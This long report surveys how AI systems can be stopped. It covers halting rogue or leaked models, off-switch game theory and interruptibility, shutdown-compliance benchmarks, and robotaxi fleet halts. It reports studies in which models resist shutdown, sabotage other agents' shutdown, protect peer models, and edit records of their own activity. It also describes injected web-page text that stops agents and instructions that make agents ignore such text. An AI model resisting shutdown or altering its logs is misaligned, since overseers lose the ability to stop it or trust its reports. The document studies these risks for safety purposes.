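Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, conclude that once powerful weights reach the public or malicious actors, preventing their use becomes "very challenging". All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. They judge that limiting the release of weights faces no technological hurdles, while protecting weights from theft needs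 significant further effort. The measures that work after a leak are the least developed. Models that run only on particular hardware would make a leaked file much less useful, but in the researchers' assessment they do not yet exist even as working prototypes.

People who favour publishing weights can reply that the lack of a remote switch is one of the benefits. A hospital that runs its own copy keeps its system when a foreign company or government turns a service off. This argument is persuasive for models that can do little harm, but weaker for a model that can break into other people's computers, because the people at risk did not choose to run it.

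Criminals already use agents that no developer can switch off. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes software that coordinates groups of agents that look for security weaknesses. It began as a legitimate testing tool, but attackers now often combine it with open models or model access from illegal resellers. The security firm Infrawatch counted 10,848 services running such software on 8,105 machines. Some of these presumably belong to legitimate testers, and the count does not separate services that use open models from those that use resold access, which a provider could still cut off.

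The NCSC responded on 24 November by publishing an eight-point plan for potential victims. It includes removing services from the open internet, limiting how many requests an account can make, and planting decoys that use up an agent's time. Defenders can only restrict the agents from the receiving end, and none of the eight points is about switching them off.

### Known data centres and other people's machines

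An appendix to the MIRI paper covers an emergency in which a "rogue" AI system, one outside anyone's control, is running without permission. Barnett and colleagues consider shutting it down "relatively technically straightforward" if it is confined to data centres, but they are unsure whether a shutdown is technically feasible if it has spread widely across personal computers.

How hard it is to shut down every copy depends mostly on how hard the copies are to find. Investigators might trace a system through its internet address to a few data centres, whose operators can cut the power. But the copies might be running on a botnet, a network of computers that an attacker has hijacked without their owners' knowledge. Investigators would then have to find thousands of machines in homes and offices, which Barnett and colleagues think could be "effectively impossible".

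The size of the best models makes it harder for copies to spread to home computers. A model with a trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. A top gaming graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take 16 of them. The model could be split between homes, but ordinary internet connections would make it run very slowly. Smaller models fit on one card and are improving, so this protection is likely to weaken.

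Barnett and colleagues also list ways to slow the spread. Cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms could check that their customers are real people, which would make it harder for an AI system to rent computers or earn money. Governments could look for software weaknesses before an AI system exploits them, and run publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with it.

Such measures can work without being perfect. If each copy makes one new copy a day and runs for two days before someone stops it, it leaves two successors, and the number of copies grows. If identity checks halve the rate of copying and better tracing cuts survival to half a day, each copy leaves only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 successors on average. An outbreak of 1,000 copies would then produce about 250 more, then about 62, and would die out after roughly 1,330 in total. But a copy stored unused on a disconnected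 drive attracts no attention, and somebody could start it again a year later.

### Halting someone else's agent from outside

When nobody can find an agent's operator, a website the agent visits may still be able to influence it through the text on its pages. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures whether such text can make a misused agent stop.

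The researchers gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests, including collecting personal data, harassment and scanning sites for weaknesses. They placed one of four kinds of text on the second page each agent opened. A run counted as a success only if the agent stopped as soon as it encountered the text. The main success rate excluded runs in which the agent refused the request before reaching the text. The researchers also gave 250 harmless tasks to agents built on GPT-5.2 to see whether the same text would disrupt legitimate work.

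| Text on the page | Harmful runs halted at once, average | Harmless tasks completed (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Text refined by automated trial and error | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten instruction to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| String of characters optimised against another model | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Results varied widely around these averages. The refined text halted 98% of runs by Grok-4.3 agents that could see images. Averaged over all four kinds of text, the rate was 46% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Gemma4, a model with published weights. When the researchers told the Grok-4.3 agents in advance to ignore stop signals on web pages, the share of all runs that the refined text halted fell from 71% to 31%. An operator who wants an agent to keep going can therefore remove much of the effect with a few sentences of instruction. The legal notice halted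 almost no runs by a model whose safety training had been removed.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that even these rates are upper limits, because every agent that reached the second page saw the text. A real agent might never open the right page, or might cut the text to save space. If half the agents saw it, an average rate of 47% would fall to about 24%. The researchers ran each combination only once, tested only web agents, and did not measure whether the harmful tasks would have succeeded.

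The bigger obstacle to using such text widely is its effect on harmless tasks, since a handwritten instruction that stops nearly every agent would also stop a customer's shopping assistant. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only where misuse does the most damage, such as account settings, payment pages or bulk downloads. That seems reasonable as an extra barrier for one website, but it is a poor way to stop a system with many copies. If 1,000 copies read the best of these texts, about 530 would not stop immediately.

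### Last resorts

Some people have proposed much more drastic measures for a rogue AI system that has already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a preliminary study from the US think tank RAND, examines three: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools deployed against the rogue system. Vermeer chose measures that someone could in principle carry out alone and quickly, and he treats all three as extreme interventions with serious risks and trade-offs.

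None of these methods works like an ordinary off switch. An electromagnetic pulse would disable hospital computers as well as those running the AI system. Shutting down the internet would separate the copies without stopping them, since computers with power keep running offline. It would also cut off the people trying to find the copies. A specialised AI tool might do less damage, but it would have to enter other people's machines very quickly, and it would need a reliable stop of its own. Barnett and colleagues also mention electromagnetic weapons, shutting down parts of the power grid and widespread cyberweapons, but only as subjects for further research.

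The options are much better while an identifiable organisation still controls the machines.

| Case | Who can stop it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The company that runs it, at every site. A customer can stop only its own use. | The weights, the customers' own programs, and any actions that other systems have accepted |
| Company-run agent | The company. The model's provider can cut off the model, and a bank or other service can block the agent's account. | Scheduled payments, work passed to outside systems, and any keys missing from the company's list |
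| Published weights | Each person who runs a copy can stop that copy, and so can a cloud provider that hosts it. Nobody can stop them all. | Every other downloaded copy |
| Unauthorised copy | Whoever controls the machine, once someone has traced the copy to it | Copies that nobody has found, and any credentials the system has stolen |

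## Whether the AI system lets itself be stopped

An operator who controls every machine an agent runs on can still fail to stop it if the agent interferes before the stop takes effect. An agent doesn't need to fear death to do this. Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* summarises an article by the psychologist Peter J. Marshall, who notes that nobody is alarmed when a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger because its battery is low. The vacuum cleaner's designers built that behaviour in, but a more capable system might develop something similar by itself, because staying on helps with almost any task.

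An agent might earn 100 points for finishing a job, with a 10% chance that an operator halts it first. If it leaves the off switch alone, it earns 90 points on average. If it disables the switch and loses one point for the effort, it earns 99, even though the scoring gives no points for survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Stuart Russell, one of its co-authors, on the same point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A designer could subtract 50 points for touching the switch, but would then have to think of every other way the agent could avoid a halt, including talking the operator out of it.

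Researchers disagree about how far this argument reaches. One mathematical version, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, relies on counting outcomes. If shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on leads to nine, and all ten are assigned values at random, shutdown comes out best only one time in ten. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that how an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about how it will behave. The objection seems right, since developers do not choose values at random, but it does not show how a particular system will behave. That depends on the system's design and has to be tested.

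### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what kind of machine would have a reason to leave its off switch working. In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person, U, is uncertain. The robot's goal is to do what is best for that person, and it has three options:

- Act without asking, which yields U.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or presses the off switch.

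A person who always judges correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger, and that is never worse than acting or switching off. Taking the average E over everything the robot considers possible:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot considers both a positive and a negative U possible.

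Suppose the invoice agent is about to pay a new supplier. It estimates a 70% chance that the payment is worth $10,000 and a 30% chance that the supplier is a fraud, which would cost the company $20,000. It can ask the finance director first.

| Choice | Calculation, in thousands of dollars | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Pay without asking | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 1 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a director who never errs | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 | 7 |
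| Ask a director who errs with probability e | 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e | 7 − 13e |

Asking is the best choice as long as 7 − 13e is greater than 1, so the director can be wrong up to about 46% of the time. If she decided by tossing a coin, asking would be worth only 0.5, and the agent would do better to pay without asking. The agent has no reason to keep a switch that goes off at random, so her decision has to carry information about whether the payment is good.

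An agent that is certain of its own judgement gains nothing by asking. If it is sure the payment is worth 10, paying yields 10 and asking yields 10 × (1 − e), where e is the director's error rate, so asking is worse if the director ever makes mistakes. High confidence has nearly the same effect as certainty. If the agent is 99% sure instead of 70%, paying yields 9.7 and asking yields 9.9 − 10.1e, so asking is best only if the director errs less than about 2% of the time.

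An agent that spends a year learning what its company wants should become more confident that it knows, which gives it less reason to defer when people try to stop it. Little is lost if that confidence is justified, but an agent that has learned the wrong lesson stops deferring when the company needs the switch.

A machine shouldn't always defer to a person who tries to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the child switch it off. But a machine that decides who is competent to stop it could also underrate a competent adult. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might hold, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. Both versions of the model assume that the machine aims to benefit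 the person, and neither explains how to build such a machine.

### Learning from interruptions

A system can also learn to avoid being stopped. In reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions bring it more reward. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, worry that a system that loses reward whenever someone presses its stop button may learn to disable the button. They call a system safely interruptible if it learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

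Imagine that the invoice agent learns this way. Each morning it opens either the foreign invoices, worth 10 points, or the domestic ones, worth 6. Staff halt half of the foreign sessions for checks, and a halted session earns nothing, so foreign sessions earn 5 points on average. Whether the agent starts avoiding foreign invoices depends on how it learns:

- A method called Sarsa rates a choice by what the agent actually did next, halts included. It rates the foreign invoices at 5 and switches to the domestic ones.
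- Q-learning rates a choice by the best action available next, even if someone prevented the agent from taking it. It still rates the foreign invoices at 10, so the halts do not change its preference.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a related fix in which the system is updated after an interruption roughly as if it had received the reward it expected. In the example, a halted foreign session would count as 10 points.

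These results cover what a system learns from being interrupted, but not what an agent can work out in advance from everything it has read, such as that a halted job stays unfinished. They also do not cover an agent's written memory. After several halts, the invoice agent might write in its notes that foreign invoices lead to stoppages. A later session could read the notes and avoid those invoices even if the learning rule had been corrected, because the correction would not change the notes.

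### Thornley's shutdown problem

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the shutdown problem as designing an agent that people can safely turn off, that neither blocks nor forces its own shutdown, and that otherwise pursues its objectives effectively. The problem would be easy without the last requirement, because a machine that does nothing would not resist shutdown.

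The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that a large class of agents cannot meet all of these requirements. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out his assumptions. They include transitive preferences, meaning that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The agent's preferences also do not depend on which other options are available, and it plans by reasoning backwards from its last choice. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed.

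The agent therefore needs to have no preference between the two. Exact indifference is fragile, because a slight improvement to one option, such as one more paid invoice, would create a preference. Thornley instead proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would rank one five-day run above another but have no preference between a three-day run and a five-day run, even after a small improvement to either.

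Say the invoice agent has a 50% chance of being halted on Wednesday and otherwise runs until Friday. It could cut that chance to 1%, but the effort would leave one invoice unpaid.

| | Leaves the switch alone | Interferes |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices paid if halted on Wednesday | 20 | 19 |
| Invoices paid if it runs until Friday | 40 | 39 |
| Average | 30 | 38.8 |

An agent that maximises the average interferes with the switch, but one that compares only runs of equal length leaves it alone because it finds interference worse on both days.

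The proposal depends on training that instils this pattern of preferences and keeps it in place in unfamiliar situations. An agent with these preferences would not sacrifice anything to avoid being halted, but it would not go out of its way to keep the switch working either. If deleting an old folder speeds up the payments, the agent has no reason to spare the folder, even if it contains the stop script. Operators would still need to protect the switch from accidents.

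In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) suggest building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that this would provide a tripwire, presumably because a system that gained a dangerous new ability would use it to turn itself off. An older objection is that such a system might manipulate people into shutting it down, for instance by threatening to misbehave, but Goldstein and Robinson think designers can overcome this. The idea still seems poorly suited to a system that has to run unattended for months, because its operators would depend on it never finding a way to get shut down early.

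### How current models respond to an order to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) tested seven models by inserting a stop request into records of work in progress. The records came from two benchmarks of software tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. Each model was tested with six wordings of the request at ten positions in each of 150 records, for a total of 63,000 tests. The agent's instructions named a trusted operator, and the agent could check the request's digital signature before it answered. The study counted postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task as non-compliance.

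The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The researchers also ran the benchmark tests without a trusted operator or a signature check. In another test without the check, they hid unauthorised stop requests in data an agent had to read, so the correct response was to keep working.

| Model, on Terminal-Bench | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped on an unauthorised request |
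|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The last two columns show a trade-off between ignoring genuine stop requests and obeying unauthorised ones. Gemini nearly always obeyed genuine requests, but an outsider who can get text into its input could probably stop it too. Fable 5 ignored almost all the unauthorised requests, but it also ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones when it had no signature to check. With a signature, it obeyed every genuine request on this benchmark. This is good evidence for giving agents a clear procedure for stop orders, but the signature may not explain all of the improvement, because the runs without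 it also lacked the rest of the procedure.

In the developers' sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed that the order was genuine. Some agents put the unfinished task first. When Kimi K3 received a warning about its computing budget that included an order to stop, it treated the warning as a reason to hurry and apply its fix before the budget ran out. Other cases look more like mistakes. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses in these sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

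As with the outlet switches in a data centre, low failure rates add up when many agents have to stop together. If each of 100 agents independently ignores 1.4% of stop orders, the chance that all of them stop at the first order is about 24%. The chance may be higher if the agents are copies of one model, because copies probably tend to fail together.

These tests measure whether an agent keeps working after an order to stop, not whether it would sabotage the kill switch. An agent that merely keeps working is a much smaller problem for an operator who can revoke its credentials than for one who can only type a message telling it to stop.

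### Interference with another agent's shutdown

When several agents work together, one may interfere with the shutdown of another. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents that each accept human oversight can become resistant to it as a group. Competition could cause this. Asking the director was worth 7 to the invoice agent, but if a rival's agent would take the same deal nine times in ten while she decided, asking would be worth only 0.7. Paying at once would be worth 1, so the agent would do better not to ask, and the rival's agent would face the same pressure.

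On 23 September 2026, Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff published *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, a study of 17 AI models. Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, reports that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. Interference was more common when the shutdown was harder to reverse and when more agents took part. Explicitly instructing agents not to interfere reduced interference but did not eliminate it.

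The trade publication etailment, in *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), gives more of the conditions, relaying an account by the German technology site Golem.de:

| Condition | Reported effect on interference |
|---|---|
| The agent facing shutdown was unfamiliar | Lower |
| The setting presented shutdown as routine | Much lower |
| The agents had an unrelated task | Almost none |
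| The agents' own task triggered the shutdown | Higher again |

In the basic set-up, the agents had no task to finish and were only supposed to explore their environment. The coffee argument therefore explains the 38.3% poorly, since a halt would not have stopped the agents from reaching a goal.

The effect of an unrelated task is reassuring for most businesses, because their agents nearly always have other work to do. The rise when the task itself triggered a shutdown is more worrying, because some companies use one agent to supervise others. A supervisor agent that can stop other agents is convenient, but on this evidence it should not be the only way to stop them.

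Other experiments support the same conclusion. In April 2026, Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* reported that researchers at two University of California campuses had found models acting to keep other models from being turned off. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes a test of four models in which the presence of a peer also affected decisions about a model's own shutdown. The rate at which GPT-4o acted to preserve itself rose from 1% to 43%, and that of Gemini 3 Flash from 2% to 83%. Some of the models tested are now old, and the results varied too much between models for an average to describe any one of them well.

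### Rival explanations

Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that some models interfered with a shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even with an explicit instruction not to. Such a high rate does not establish that a model is trying to survive. The models had unfinished tasks, so they may have interfered because the order to complete the task conflicted with the order to allow the shutdown. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which examines an earlier version of this experiment, concludes that the set-up has too many confounding factors to provide compelling evidence of self-preservation.

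Ambiguity does not seem to fully explain why models resist shutdown. According to Digi24, when models were told that shutdown comes first, resistance disappeared in one experiment, but some remained in a much larger one. Marshall regards the reason as an open question.

Models may also be acting out a role from fiction. Their training text includes stories in which machines resist being switched off, and an experiment in which a companion faces permanent shutdown resembles those stories. Models interfere less when the shutdown is framed as routine, which fits this explanation. The same result would also fit if models respond to how final the shutdown looks, which is one reason to ask whether a promise of preservation would change their behaviour.

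Models can also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. This could raise or lower the rates, since a model might behave better under observation or might treat the test as a game. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were significantly less likely to recognise tests built from real developers' sessions as evaluations, so the 1.4% in those sessions is probably a better guide to ordinary use than the benchmark figures. However, it comes from coding work with seven models, and the sessions were replays with no real business at risk.

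An agent may resist being stopped because it is confused, playing a role or pursuing a goal. The cause matters little to an operator whose agent is deleting files, but it helps predict whether the resistance will continue. Clearer instructions should fix confusion, while resistance that comes from competent pursuit of a goal would probably grow as models improve and their tasks become longer.

### When the disposition matters less

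The chance that an agent defeats a stop is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Suppose an agent tries in one emergency out of ten. If the stop is a script on the agent's own machine and half of the attempts succeed, the agent defeats 5% of stops. If the stop is on separate hardware and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, it defeats 0.01%. Halving how often the agent tries would lower the 5% to 2.5%, whereas moving the stop to separate hardware would lower it by a factor of 500.

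For a kill switch to work, the agent must have no access to it, either directly or through other agents. The agent must also be unable to copy itself elsewhere before it is stopped. If a supervisor agent controls the switch, the supervisor's disposition matters as much as that of the agent it supervises.

Even if the switch is separate from the agent, the agent can affect whether anyone uses it. The agent writes many of the logs and reports that people rely on to notice a problem, and the agents in the AI Security Institute's tests edited records of their own activity. An agent could also give a worried operator a persuasive explanation. A separate switch protects the stop signal and the hardware but does little to help people detect a problem or decide to stop the agent, so an operator who relies on it also needs records that the agent cannot alter.

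The separation can erode over a long run. The invoice agent may have no access to the credential server in its first month, but by the ninth, an engineer tired of renewing its bank credential by hand may have given it permission to do so itself. After that, the company can stop the payments by letting the credential expire only if the agent chooses not to renew it.

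## What happens to the task when the system stops

Even a stop that works perfectly leaves a task unfinished, and it is safe only if the system can reach a safe state. If the invoice agent halts on a Thursday night, some suppliers get their money late, but if the software that flies an airliner halts over the ocean, everyone on board may die.

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can respond to a fault by halting. A lift is fail-safe because its brakes clamp when the power fails, and the passengers wait for help. A fail-operational system has to keep working after a fault until something else takes over. An airliner's flight controls, for example, must keep working until the pilots land.

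Fail-operational design needs more equipment. Two computers that compare results can detect a fault but can't identify which one is faulty, so both have to stop. With three computers, the two that agree can outvote the third and keep running. This protection is meant to be temporary. If each computer fails about once in 10,000 hours, the chance that one of the remaining two also fails is about 1 in 5,000 when the plane lands within an hour, but it would be about 3% if the handover took a week.

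Many AI agents fall between these two types, because a halt that is harmless for an hour can become dangerous after several days. The operator therefore needs to know how long the work can wait and who will do it while the agent is stopped.

### Walking robots

Cutting power to a robot arm bolted to the floor usually makes it safe, but a walking humanoid robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. *Beyond the Collision*, a vendor-written article in Machine Design, warns that cutting the humanoid's power would cause a fall that might be more dangerous than the original hazard.

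A simple calculation supports the warning. If a rigid robot of height L pivots at its feet and topples, its head hits the floor at √(3gL), where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, that is about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. A real robot would probably fold at the knees and land more slowly, but it could still badly injure someone standing next to it.

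A better stop has the robot sit or kneel before cutting its own power, much like a category 1 stop. Its sensors, motors and balance software have to keep working for those few seconds, so the robot has to be briefly fail-operational. If the balance software has failed, the robot may be unable to lower itself safely, and the only protection left is to keep people out of its reach.

Standards do not yet adequately address walking robots. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the main standard for industrial robots, covers emergency, protective and normal stops, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements*. It also covers "monitored standstill", in which a robot holds still with its motors powered while a safety function monitors for movement. This suits a walking robot better than an immediate power cut, but the robot still falls if the safety function responds to movement by cutting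 the power.

BSI, the UK's national standards body, says that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobile robots, and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap, but it was still a committee draft in June 2026. Until ISO publishes it, a factory that buys a walking robot has to rely heavily on its own and the manufacturer's assessment of how the robot should stop.

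### The Cruise collision

When a driverless car cannot continue its trip, it is supposed to reach a "minimal-risk condition", for example by parking at the roadside. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the industry definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk need not be minimal.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. Koopman reconstructs the next nine seconds from reports that Cruise commissioned.

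| Time after the robotaxi hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car was travelling at 18.6 mph. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 seconds | The car came to a stop with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 seconds | The car began to pull over, dragging her along |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connected to the car, which was still moving |
| 5.8 seconds | Slipping wheels triggered a gradual stop |
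| 8.8 seconds | The car came to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The car stopped for a twentieth of a second and should have remained still. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software was designed to either pull over or stay put after a collision, depending on the type. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact on a busy road, but the software had misidentified what the car had hit. Without the wheel slip, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

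Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said the updated version would have kept the car still. The company's analysis found that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fault that rare would be very hard to find by test driving.

Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should wait briefly for remote staff before moving. This seems right, since the staff connected within five seconds. He also suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because earlier robotaxis had angered the public by stopping and blocking traffic.

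### When a whole fleet halts

Waiting for remote staff works only if someone is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

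City officials at a hearing cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Some cars must have stalled more than once, because Waymo had only a little over 800 in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

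Waymo had enough remote operators for ordinary days. In March 2026 it had 70 for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Suppose all 70 are on duty and each request takes a minute. If 800 cars ask for help at different times over an hour, about 13 requests arrive each minute and hardly any car waits. If all 800 ask at the same moment, the last car waits about 12 minutes. The power cut was a common-cause failure because it made cars everywhere need help at once. It also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which may have made the cars harder to reach.

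The people who needed to move the cars had trouble reaching Waymo too, and one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, says the mayor could not get through at first, and Waymo suspended the service after he wrote to its co-chief executive. Waymo then told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. This planned halt was much safer than hundreds of separate stops in traffic lanes. Since July 2026, California law has required robotaxi companies to have a person answer emergency crews within 30 seconds.

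Clearing a stalled fleet can also depend on the order in which the cars move. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. A remote worker who helps each car separately may tell one to go while another is still stalled in front of it.

Another fleet stopped in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Starting at 8.57 p.m., at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis halted in the road. Caixin Global (2026) reports minor collisions and passengers stuck on an expressway, and Gioino (2026) writes that some people were trapped for up to two hours. Police reported no injuries. The doors opened, but some passengers were reluctant to step out into heavy traffic (GDN Online), and they were safe inside only as long as nothing hit the car.

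Police blamed a "system failure", and Caixin Global reported that the suspected failure triggered safety stops. If so, each car may have followed its safety rules while the fleet blocked the roads. A car whose sensors and steering still work could use its last minute of operation to leave the traffic lane, even without a network connection. But the Cruise collision shows why designers can't make this automatic after every fault.

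Restarting took much longer than stopping. Chinese regulators suspended new robotaxi licences in April, and The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that they had resumed issuing them by late July. Apollo Go returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts in August. It had not disclosed the cause of the failure by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

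A system that is harmless when it stops may not stay that way. On 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in holiday traffic in San Francisco, and some ran out of battery and needed towing (Clark, 2026, *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*). A stationary robotaxi still uses power for its computers and sensors, so after hours of waiting it may be unable to move out of the way.

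### Depending on one AI provider

Office work can also stop at many organisations at once when they share a supplier. On 10 June 2025, an outage disrupted ChatGPT and other companies' products built on OpenAI's models for much of the day. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations. That was an ordinary software fault, but a sudden halt of a popular AI model could interrupt some of the same services.

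One objection to kill switches is that a widely used model becomes too disruptive to switch off. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told McEachran that if a model suddenly became unavailable, workflows built on it "could be disrupted overnight". An operator who expects that much damage will want very strong evidence before shutting the model down.

Whether a model's popularity is a reason to delay stopping it depends on the fault. If the model gives every hospital wrong drug doses, the harm grows with the number of users just as the disruption from stopping does, so popularity is no reason to wait. If one customer's agent is attacking other computers, having more users increases the disruption from halting the model for everyone but not the harm from that agent, so the provider should try to stop that agent first. The case for waiting is strongest when the provider can't tell which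 agents are dangerous and has to halt all of them or none.

### A hospital scheduling agent

Users can limit the damage from a halt by preparing for it. A hospital's AI agent might, for example, handle 500 scheduling requests a day, 50 of them urgent. If the agent stopped for a day and nobody took over, each routine request might cost the hospital $20 in wasted time and empty slots, and each urgent one $400, for a total of 450 × $20 + 50 × $400 = $29,000. This leaves out the most serious harm, which is that a patient's condition may get worse during the delay.

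The hospital could prepare in several ways:

| Preparation | Cost of a one-day stop | Yearly cost of keeping it ready |
|---|---|---|
| None | $29,000 | $0 |
| Throttling, so that the agent handles only urgent requests and a clerk approves each one | $9,300 | $10,000 |
| An older version of the model, which handles 80% of requests | $5,800 | $40,000 |
| Four trained clerks, without a rehearsed handover | $25,600 | $7,200 |
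| Four trained clerks, with a rehearsed handover | $8,000 | $15,200 |

Throttling reduces the cost because the most important work continues. NDTV Profit, relaying a Bloomberg report, lists several measures short of a full shutdown, including blocking users, cutting network access and reducing computing power. The hospital's yearly $10,000 pays for building and testing the restricted mode. This mode would suit an agent that keeps double-booking routine appointments, since a clerk can check 50 urgent bookings in a day. If the agent has been copying patients' records, the hospital should stop it completely.

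The older version causes the least disruption on the day, but the hospital has to keep it running and test it whenever the scheduling software changes. It may also have the same fault as the new version, and it stops too if the provider has to halt all its models. A model from another provider avoids this last problem, but the hospital then has to maintain a second set of connections and permissions.

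Clerks are the only option in the table that doesn't need an AI model. Each can handle 40 requests a day and costs $300, so four can handle 160 for $1,200. Without a rehearsed handover, they spend half the day working out what the agent has already done and take requests in no particular order. They complete 80, about eight of them urgent. With a rehearsed handover, they start at once from an hourly list that puts urgent cases first. They finish all 50 urgent requests and 110 routine ones, and the cost of the stop falls by more than two thirds.

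Training each clerk for half a day every month costs $7,200 a year. Two half-day rehearsals add about $8,000, because the hospital has to turn the agent off and accept some delays. Together they pay for themselves if the agent stops for even one full day a year, and they make people more willing to use the switch. If a real fault would cost $200,000, the earlier decision rule justifies a one-day stop once the chance of a fault reaches 14.5% without preparation, or 4% with the clerks prepared.

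The clerks can't replace the agent for long. They leave 340 routine requests unfinished each day, so a five-day stop would create a backlog of 1,700. The hospital would need to hire temporary staff or bring in another model before then. Over several years, the hospital may also be tempted to cut the training, especially if the agent has never failed.

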